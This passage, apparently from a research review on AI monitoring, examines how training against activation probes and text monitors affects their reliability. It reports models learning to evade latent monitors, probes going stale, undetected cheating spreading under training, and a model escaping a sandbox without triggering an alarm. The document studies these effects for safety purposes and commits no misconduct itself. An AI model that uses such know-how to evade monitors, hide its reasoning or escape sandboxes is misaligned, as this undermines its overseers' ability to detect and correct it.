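The honesty gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best version of each model using the same 100 MASK questions on which they report results. A score from 100 questions also has a standard error of about five percentage points. The improvement from 0.47 to 0.75 is too large for either problem to explain, but the ranking of the three kinds of probe is uncertain.

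### What the fresh probes were reading

Libon and colleagues fitted the fresh probes by running the original labelled answers through the trained models. Good results from these probes show that a trained model still represents harmful text as harmful when reading it. A monitor in deployment would instead read the model's activations while the model writes its own answers, the activations that training penalized.

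The same mismatch existed during training, because the hinge loss applied to the model's new answers while the probe updates used the old ones. If the model began to represent its own harmful answers differently from those written by others, updating the probe would not necessarily correct for the difference.

In an appendix, the researchers tested fresh probes on other data, with 100 examples of each class. On the harmfulness data, the largest drop was from 0.97 to 0.91, and most differences were no more than 0.02. The main result is therefore unlikely to depend on one data set. But the original model wrote the answers to the prompts used in fine-tuning, so this test didn't use the trained model's own writing either. They also chose the best layer for each figure, which slightly inflates all the AUROCs, including those from before training.

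The weakest results were on MASK, the data set on which honesty had improved. The probe's AUROC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Training did little harm to monitoring here, but the probe, which was fitted to instructed lies, was already poor at recognizing lies told under pressure.

One published example uses a trained model's own text. When asked how to make a bomb, the model wrote a recipe instead. A fresh probe gave the recipe a low average score but still fired on the word "bomb", so the concept was clearly still present. However, a monitor that uses the maximum token score could raise a false alarm here.

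Testing thoroughly on the model's own answers would be difficult, because a model that has mostly stopped giving harmful answers produces few positive examples. Researchers could get more by prompting or steering the model until it misbehaves, but its activations might then differ from those during spontaneous misbehaviour.

### Broken text and short-lived safety

The trained models hardly ever refused. In models trained with updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. Some responses steered towards a harmless topic, and others looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. A large share, especially from Mistral, was disrupted text, such as one repeated sentence or a list of bare numbers. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, mentions only the harmless reinterpretations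 and cheerful changes of subject.

Disrupted text gets a low harmfulness score, so the scores alone overstate how well the models behave. The damage seems mostly limited to harmful requests, where the KL penalty didn't apply. The models kept most of their general ability and refused at most 6% of safe prompts that sound dangerous. The answers in the honesty experiment stayed coherent, so that experiment is better evidence that pressure from a probe can produce a useful behaviour.

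The models trained with updated probes also held up well against two standard jailbreak attacks, with harmfulness scores of at most 0.14. Neither attack was adapted to this kind of training, so Libon and colleagues say the results cannot establish security. They cite Bailey and colleagues' earlier finding that adaptive attacks can defeat defences that rely on activations.

Ordinary fine-tuning removed the new behaviour. Training one of the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83, while the score of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest that further training easily overrides the small adapter, but they did not test this. A developer using this method would at least have to apply it last, or repeat it after every later round of training.

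### What happened to the original probe

A refit test doesn't show whether a monitor already running would still work. In the Goodfire study *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish five levels of monitoring: reusing the original probe, fitting a new linear probe at the same layer, fitting a nonlinear probe there, moving to another layer, and using a different model to judge the text. They repeated the harmfulness experiment with the same data and KL penalty and measured several of these levels.

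Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, with little difference between training against a frozen probe and an updated one. New linear probes still reached 0.84 to 0.86. A common shift of all activations cannot alone explain the original probe's decline, because it would leave the AUROC unchanged and the operator could correct for it with a new threshold.

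Some decline in a probe's performance might be normal, since probes can become outdated without any pressure to evade them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while a model trained on an ordinary coding reward, and a probe refitted during training fell to 0.792. But in Fel and colleagues' experiment, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.87 on a model trained without a penalty for harm, and 0.84 to 0.86 when it served as a reward without gradients passing through it.

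They also tested the effect of the gradient through the probe more directly, by adding the hinge loss of a frozen probe on the model's own activations to a loss that acted only on the model's output probabilities. This addition lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. They ran each setting only once, but the comparisons all suggest that the gradient through the probe causes most of the drop in AUROC.

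Rotation turned out to be a poor sign of evasion. Training Mistral with a reward from a frozen copy of the model rotated the direction between its average harmful and harmless activations by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can rotate a long way while the old one still separates the classes. The 90-degree rotation that Libon and colleagues measured between probe weights, rather than between average activations, is therefore weak evidence of evasion by itself.

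A model's behaviour can also improve while its original probe fails. Fel and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, while a forbidden file gave the exact number. A penalty with gradients through the probe almost eliminated peeking at the file within about ten updates, and the model learned to solve nearly all the puzzles honestly. By update 150, the original probe's balanced accuracy on recordings of earlier behaviour had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57, while a new probe reached at least 0.97. The old probe would therefore have been almost useless for detecting whether the model had started peeking again.

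### Penalizing use instead of presence

The hinge loss penalizes the *presence* of a concept in the activations. Fel and colleagues also tried penalizing how much the model's output depends on the concept. If s(h) is the output, such as the score for one class, and v is the direction of the concept, the simplest version of this penalty is

(∇s(h) · v)².

For a linear output s = u·h, the gradient is u, so the penalty is (u·v)². The penalty is zero when the output does not depend on the direction v, even if the activations vary strongly along it, so the concept can stay in the direction the monitor reads.

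One test used an image classifier that tells land birds from water birds, trained on photographs where the background always matched the bird. The classifier had learned to rely on the background and got only 51.6% right in its worst category. Penalizing its use of the background raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. With the simplest version of the penalty, applied at the last layer, the original background detector kept an AUROC near 1. Some of the more accurate versions also multiply the gradient by the size of the activation along the background direction v. The network could then reduce the penalty by no longer representing the background, and the detector fell towards chance.

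They used one of these multiplied versions to limit sycophancy in a 7-billion-parameter language model, where it did much less harm. The original detector's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe was still perfect. It is uncertain how well the approach would work for deception, because it only helps if the model can do its task without using the concept.

### Networks that need the hidden feature

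The language models in these experiments could usually satisfy the probe by giving a different answer. A toy experiment from 2026 removed that option. A small network with 12 blocks had to compute 32 outputs that all depended on one shared feature. The early blocks were too small to finish the work, so the network had to carry the feature forward in some form. The loss penalized the network when a linear probe, refitted every two steps, could read the feature after the second block.

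The network still learned the task, reaching an error of about 0.007, while a network that dropped the feature after two blocks could not have got below about 0.02. Yet a linear probe fitted after training had an AUROC of only 0.62 at the monitored layer. A few layers later, linear probes could read the feature almost perfectly again.

This is outcome z at the monitored layer, but there was no run against a frozen probe for comparison, so the result can't establish that refitting caused it. Fel and colleagues made that comparison in their own small networks, which also needed one particular feature. They removed the feature's direction from the activations, which is similar to adding an extremely strong penalty, and either kept that direction fixed or updated it as the network changed.

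A simple calculation shows why the feature tends to come back. Suppose the best prediction gives the feature a weight of β and the network currently gives it a weight of b. With squared error and a standardized feature that is independent of the others, the extra loss is

½(β − b)²,

so the pull on b is β − b. Right after the removal b is zero and the pull is β, its full value. In Fel and colleagues' linear model, the first training step of size η restores a weight of ηcβ, where c measures how strongly the output layer reads the directions that remain. If the task doesn't need the feature, β is zero and nothing pulls it back.

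Nanda's guess was correct in these small networks. When the probe's direction stayed fixed, the feature soon returned in a form that a new linear probe could read perfectly. When the researchers updated the probe at least every ten steps, the linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the feature's variance, although the network still used the feature and a nonlinear probe could explain 99%. Updating every 20 steps left the feature linearly readable in this network, but not in a slightly different one that the researchers ran five times.

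### Why the language models stayed readable

The results fit together fairly well if we separate how often the probe changes from whether the task needs the feature.

| | Fixed probe or direction | Frequently updated |
|---|---|---|
| Model can behave differently | Still harmful, and a new linear probe works | Mostly harmless, and a new linear probe works |
| Task needs the feature | Feature still in use, and a new linear probe works | Feature still in use, and a new linear probe may fail |

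On this reading, frequent refitting is dangerous mainly when the model has no acceptable alternative. Nanda similarly argues that an intervention has to be very robust only if the model can't do well without breaking it. Harmful requests are an easy case because almost any other response, including nonsense, would satisfy the loss. An agent that earns its reward mostly by deceiving people would be closer to the bottom row.

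Harmfulness might also have stayed readable because the model had to keep telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The KL penalty held it to its usual answers on harmless prompts, while the probe pushed it to change its answers to harmful ones. Elazar and Goldberg's text classifiers did not need to distinguish authors by race or gender, and adversarial training made those attributes harder for a new classifier to read, though it never removed them entirely.

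The number of monitored layers probably matters less. The toy experiment monitored a single layer, so the network could make the feature readable again after that layer. Networks trained against probes at several layers did worse overall at combining the task with evasion. But Libon and colleagues also monitored only one layer in the harmfulness experiment, and new linear probes still worked there and at almost every other layer. Monitoring more layers may make evasion harder, but the number of monitored layers cannot explain why the language models stayed readable.

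Monitoring more layers also gives less protection if the probes are never updated. In Fel and colleagues' experiment, the probe used in training read only layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards because the gradient passes back through the earlier layers. An old probe at a nearby layer would therefore be a poor held-out monitor.

The length of training is harder to dismiss. Libon and colleagues' models wrote only 800 answers, over 50 steps of 16 prompts each. Fel and colleagues ran a toy network five times. The feature was still linearly readable between updates for the first 500 steps, and the network took 600 to 800 steps to become immune to its removal. Steps in a toy network and a language model are not comparable, but a short run could easily end before slow evasion appears.

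Fel and colleagues extended Mistral's training to 400 updates. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, well below chance. Reversing its scores would give 0.70, but an operator would need new labelled examples to know to reverse them. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, about the same gain as on a model trained without a penalty for harm.

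That is evidence that a somewhat longer run would not stop linear probes from detecting harmfulness. However, the activations grew during training, and the loss ignored any token whose activations were more than twice their normal size. As more tokens exceeded this limit, the probe had less effect on the model's training, so the later updates were a weaker test than the first 50.

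## What the evidence predicts for a deployed model watched by probes

The models that researchers trained against probes were research copies. Probes on public models are mostly used to detect dangerous requests from users, such as help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, so the first to try to evade them is usually a person rather than the model. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described such probes in January 2026.

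### Probes in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in a user's prompt. The task is hard because an attacker's request can look a lot like a security engineer's. Google used the findings in the probes that now run on public versions of Gemini.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. Some ran to about a million tokens, and a harmful request of 1,000 tokens makes up only about 0.1% of an average over that many. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99.1% of the attacks in long prompts. Taking the maximum instead caught them, but one probe of that type also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

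score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t,

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is a learned weight for its relevance. The probe handled long prompts even though it had trained only on short ones. Training on long prompts directly cost 22 times as much.

The table compares it with the averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a judge.

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Averaging linear probe |
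|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Missed long attacks | 3.0% | 6.1% | 99.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% | 63.3% |
| Missed attacks in adaptive red teaming | 42.5% | 20.7% | 47.6% |

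A false positive rate of 0.7% means 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts, which is too many for the probe to block users on its own. It works better as the first stage of a cascade, where the probe decides cases with very high or very low scores and a language model judges the rest. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than either detector alone, although the error bars are wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

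Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a similar cascade at Anthropic. Its linear probe reads every layer of Claude while the model is writing, so it has to judge an exchange before the exchange is over. The training labels, however, cover whole exchanges. A harmless opening would count as harmful whenever something harmful came later, and ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for such openings towards 50%. To avoid this, they weight each position t in the loss in proportion to

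e^(z_t/τ),

where z_t is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens and τ is a constant, which they set to 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange is expensive.

Anthropic ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a trial alongside the live service (a shadow deployment). The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combined the two scores to make the final decision. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, which means at most 500 false alarms per million exchanges. It used about a fortieth of the computing power that a single classifier on all traffic had needed.

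Paid testers then spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the system and found one serious vulnerability. They had found five in 569,000 attempts on an earlier cascade without a probe. At that earlier rate, they would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time, so the results don't establish whether the probe made the system harder to break, though it certainly made it cheaper to run. Experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools, also broke the earlier cascade more thoroughly than the paid testers had, which suggests that operators should not be too reassured by a good record against one group of attackers.

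### How pressure reaches a deployed model

Users who adapt are one source of pressure, and they can change only the text. The others come from the developer, sometimes by accident:

- *Rewards.* The developer uses the probe's score in training the next version. Cunningham and colleagues mention training models to better resist attempts at disguise as future work, though they do not propose rewarding a low probe score.
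- *Flagged transcripts.* The developer collects conversations that set off the monitor and trains the model to answer them differently, or deletes them from the training data. Bad conversations that the monitor missed stay in.
- *Selection.* The developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and releases one with a good monitor score.
- *Feedback during a task.* An agent whose action is blocked learns something about what the monitor objects to, even if nobody updates its weights.

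These routes carry very different amounts of information. A pass-or-fail verdict on a checkpoint provides at most one bit, so ten verdicts can single out at most one candidate in 1,024. A gradient through a linear probe provides thousands of numbers for every token. Direct pressure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly selection would damage a monitor, though it gives some idea of what the damage might look like.

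### Updates that make a probe stale

Developers also update models for reasons unrelated to monitoring. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether probes still work after such updates. He trained probes on four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One successor was distilled, meaning it was trained on 800,000 samples produced with a stronger reasoning model. The other was the developer's own chat model.

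The training prompts came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, such as "kill" in killing a Python process and killing a person. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If a rotation of θ were the only cause of lost separation, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the distance between the classes. For the distilled models, that fraction would be 0.82 to 0.86, but the probes kept 0.88 to 0.98. On a separate set of prompts, the AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053 across all the successors.

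So ordinary updates don't necessarily ruin a probe, at least if it reads the harmfulness of a prompt. The frozen probe did lose much of its accuracy during ordinary training on a coding reward, but it tracked something about the model's own work, which training is more likely to change than the meaning of a question. Tsatsos could not test reinforcement learning because the available checkpoints barely differed from their base models.

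A model update may make the operator's threshold outdated even if the AUROC doesn't change. Suppose scores on harmless prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold gives a false positive rate of 1%. If an update raises every score by 0.5, the AUROC stays the same, but the false positive rate rises to 3.4%. The operator can recalibrate the threshold using only fresh harmless examples.

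A probe's faults can also carry over to the new model. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but are not. Cunningham and colleagues' probe likewise flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did.

### Choosing a model by a monitor's verdict

Selection looks like the safest way to use a monitor in development. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 10% are bad, and a monitor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% for whole models. Ten of the 100 bad candidates pass, along with 891 of the 900 good ones. The share of bad models among those that pass is

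10 / (10 + 891) = 1.1%,

down from 10%. Nothing has taught the candidates to evade, so the monitor's errors are the same as in its original test.

Now suppose the developer trains the candidates on the verdict first. In general, if a share b of candidates is bad, the share among those that pass is

b(1 − TPR) / [b(1 − TPR) + (1 − b)(1 − FPR)].

The TPR in this formula is the rate for candidates after training, but the 90% came from a test before training. If training lowers the TPR to 50% and leaves b unchanged, 5.3% of the models that pass are bad. At a TPR of 10% the figure is 9.2%, and at 1% the monitor no longer reduces the share of bad models. The developer may see only that more candidates pass.

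Training on the verdict might also turn some bad models into good ones, as intended. But if it halves the number of bad candidates while the TPR falls to 50%, then 2.6% of the models that pass are bad, more than twice the share with selection alone. The TPR would have to stay at about 80% or higher for the halving to be worthwhile. The earlier experiments showed that whether it stays that high depends on the detector's accuracy, the KL penalty and how often the developer refits the probe.

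Selection can also fail without any training on the verdict if the candidates are not independent. Suppose 10% of training recipes always produce a bad model, and a developer whose model fails the test reruns the same recipe with a different random seed. If the monitor has a 10% chance of missing each bad model, regardless of earlier tries, a bad recipe produces a passing model within two tries 19% of the time and within five tries 41% of the time. Of the models released, 2.1% are bad with two tries allowed and 4.4% with five. With no limit, the share returns to 10%, because every recipe eventually passes. The developer should therefore investigate why a model failed, since rerunning the recipe until a model passes would gradually eliminate the benefit of monitoring.

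### Models trained to evade

*Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness et al., 2025) found that a model can learn to evade activation monitors it has never encountered. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) found that a model can use a monitor's past verdicts to learn to evade it, without having trained against the monitor or been told what it detects.

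Both teams deliberately trained their models to evade monitors, so they showed that models can learn to do this, but not that ordinary training teaches it. Models without this training failed to evade their monitors when instructed to, although Lyons Keenan and colleagues found weak signs of the ability in them.

The results after refitting are more worrying for anyone who relies on a refit test. New monitors fitted to the evasive model were as accurate as before on its ordinary responses, but when the model was evading, they caught only about 15% of the responses they should have flagged (give or take about 13 percentage points). The fresh probes that worked so well after Libon and colleagues' training were applied to text that other models had written. A developer would learn more from a refit test that includes cases where the model has a reason to hide what it is doing.

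### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

If deliberate training can produce evasion, ordinary reinforcement learning might produce it as a side effect. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a way of measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

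As a rough illustration, suppose a training run spreads 10,000 updates evenly over 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced by at most 100 updates, while a strategy that works in all of them can be reinforced by all 10,000, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

If the same probe penalizes cheating in every environment, then avoiding whatever the probe reacts to and doing the work honestly are both strategies of this general kind. The prediction alone does not determine which one the model learns, and the earlier experiments suggest that this depends on which is easier and earns more reward. But the prediction does imply that, if a penalty produces evasion at all, the evasion would be more general when the penalty covers many tasks than when it covers one narrow task.

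*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) deals with a related question, how training spreads traits that the reward does not target. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the trait score of a response, T_t its average over the model's responses after t updates, and ω_t the factor by which the next update multiplies a response's probability. If each response keeps the same trait score throughout, then

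T_{t+1} − T_t = Cov(ω_t, s).

A trait becomes more common exactly when training favours the responses that have it, whatever the reason. In the paper's toy models, runs with identical reward curves differed in how common the trait became over training, because different responses had the trait. A developer therefore could not tell from the reward alone whether an unwanted trait was spreading.

In an invented example of what this could mean for a monitor, a model works honestly in 80% of its responses, cheats and gets caught in 18%, and cheats undetected in 2%. Each update halves the weight of caught cheating, multiplies the weight of undetected cheating by 1.5, and leaves the weight of honest responses unchanged. Rescaling the weights to total 100% gives the new shares.

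| Updates | Responses that cheat | Share of cheating that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 90% |
| 1 | 13% | 75% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 12% | 10% |
| 6 | 22% | 1% |

In the first update, the covariance is −0.07 for cheating in general and +0.013 for undetected cheating. The model actually cheats less for a while. Stopping after two updates would have halved the cheating, but a developer who looked only at alarms would keep training, because alarms fall throughout.

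Price's full equation has a second term, the average of ω times the change in a response's own trait score. The toy models set this term to zero, but it can be nonzero for a probe that reads the model being trained, because an update can change the activations for the same text. The term corresponds to the drift that Wong and colleagues separated from evasion through the text.

### Text monitors are getting weaker

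For most agents today, the monitor is a second language model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight was likely to change. They expected its foundations to erode unless someone intervened. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) followed up on 2 December with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). In the report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

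A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports some of the institute's figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

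In another test, models were asked to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of episodes, so about 16% of all episodes ended in an undetected escape. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. According to 凤凰网, the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

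None of these monitors read activations, so the results affect probes only indirectly. If a model can do 40 minutes of a student's work without writing anything, only a white-box monitor can detect more of the reasoning that matters. That makes probes more valuable but also harder to build, because developers need labelled examples and it is difficult to label a plan that the model never wrote down. Developers who lose confidence in text monitors may also be tempted to use probes in training, which would add pressure on the model to evade the probes they have come to depend on.

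Tests are becoming harder to interpret. AISI found that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A probe threshold set on such transcripts may not work for a model that believes it is deployed.

### Keeping a monitor out of training

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes the best-known case for leaving monitors out of training in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the methods they use to find out what it is thinking, because the model would learn to defeat those methods and the developer would have no way to notice.

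By contrast, Neel Nanda argues that training usually finds whatever is easiest to learn, which may well be honest behaviour. The language-model experiments mostly support him, while Mowshowitz's warning fits better with the cases where the original probes stopped working and where small networks hid a feature they needed.

A developer could also train against one monitor and hold others out. This does not fully answer Mowshowitz, because the held-out monitors help only if they catch bad models that the first one misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, 1.1% of the models that pass the first monitor are bad. Adding a second monitor with the same error rates lowers that share to 0.11% if the two make independent errors, and to about 0.56% if the second catches half of the bad models that the first one missed. If the second misses exactly the same bad models, the share does not fall.

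The evidence suggests that monitors of the same kind are a poor check on one another. Wong and colleagues' held-out judges lost accuracy along with the judge used in training, and so did Fel and colleagues' old probes at nearby layers.

Monitors of different kinds work better together than monitors of the same kind. On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also worked better than combining the two text classifiers, although the team chose the weights on the same data they tested on. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that each of their evasive models fooled mainly the type of activation monitor it had trained against. But they warn that this may result from how they trained the models, and that a model that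 learned evasion naturally might fool several types at once.

A held-out monitor also becomes less reliable with use. Each time a developer rejects a model because of the monitor's result and trains another, the monitor becomes part of the selection process, and the calculation about rerun recipes applies to it. It is best used rarely, with a record of every use. The developer can still refit it to each new model, as long as neither the labelled examples nor the scores get into that model's training.

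### Predictions, and what would refute them

These predictions are only as strong as the experiments behind them, most of which used small models and short training runs.

If a developer updates a model without using its harmful-prompt probe in training, the probe's AUROC should stay within about 0.05 of its previous value, though the probe will often need a new threshold. A drop of more than 0.1 across several model families would refute this prediction if newly trained probes still work. Probes that track the model's own work are already an exception.

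**If users adapt and the developer only retrains the probe on their attacks**, well-equipped attackers should keep getting through. A probe would contradict this prediction if it kept its false positive rate under 1% while stopping new attackers who had full access to the model, several kinds of attack and a hundred times the usual computing budget.

If a developer selects among candidate models by monitor score a few times, independently each time, the monitor should stay about as accurate as before. The developer could test this by planting models known to be bad among the candidates. The prediction is wrong if, after a handful of selections, the monitor misses far more newly planted models than its original error rate implies.

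**If training uses the probe as a reward or a direct penalty and an honest response is easy to find**, behaviour should improve and a newly trained probe should still work, though the original probe may not. It would count against this prediction if the model kept misbehaving in its own responses and newly trained probes could no longer detect it, even though honest responses would have scored just as well.

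**If the model can earn its reward only by doing what the probe penalizes**, frequently refitting the probe should eventually make the penalized property undetectable to linear probes at the monitored layers. So far this has happened only in toy networks. It would be strong evidence against this prediction if a large model kept deceiving people through thousands of updates and a newly fitted linear probe still caught its lies at the original rate.

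**If training applies the same penalty to many kinds of task**, any evasion the model learns should carry over to tasks outside the training set, as van der Weij and colleagues' framework suggests. This prediction would be wrong if evasion stayed confined to the training tasks whether the model trained in one environment or a hundred.

A held-out monitor should lose less accuracy if it is a different kind from the monitor used in training than if it is the same kind. If both kinds lost equally, the case for mixing probes and text judges would fail, particularly if this happened in a model that nobody had trained to evade.
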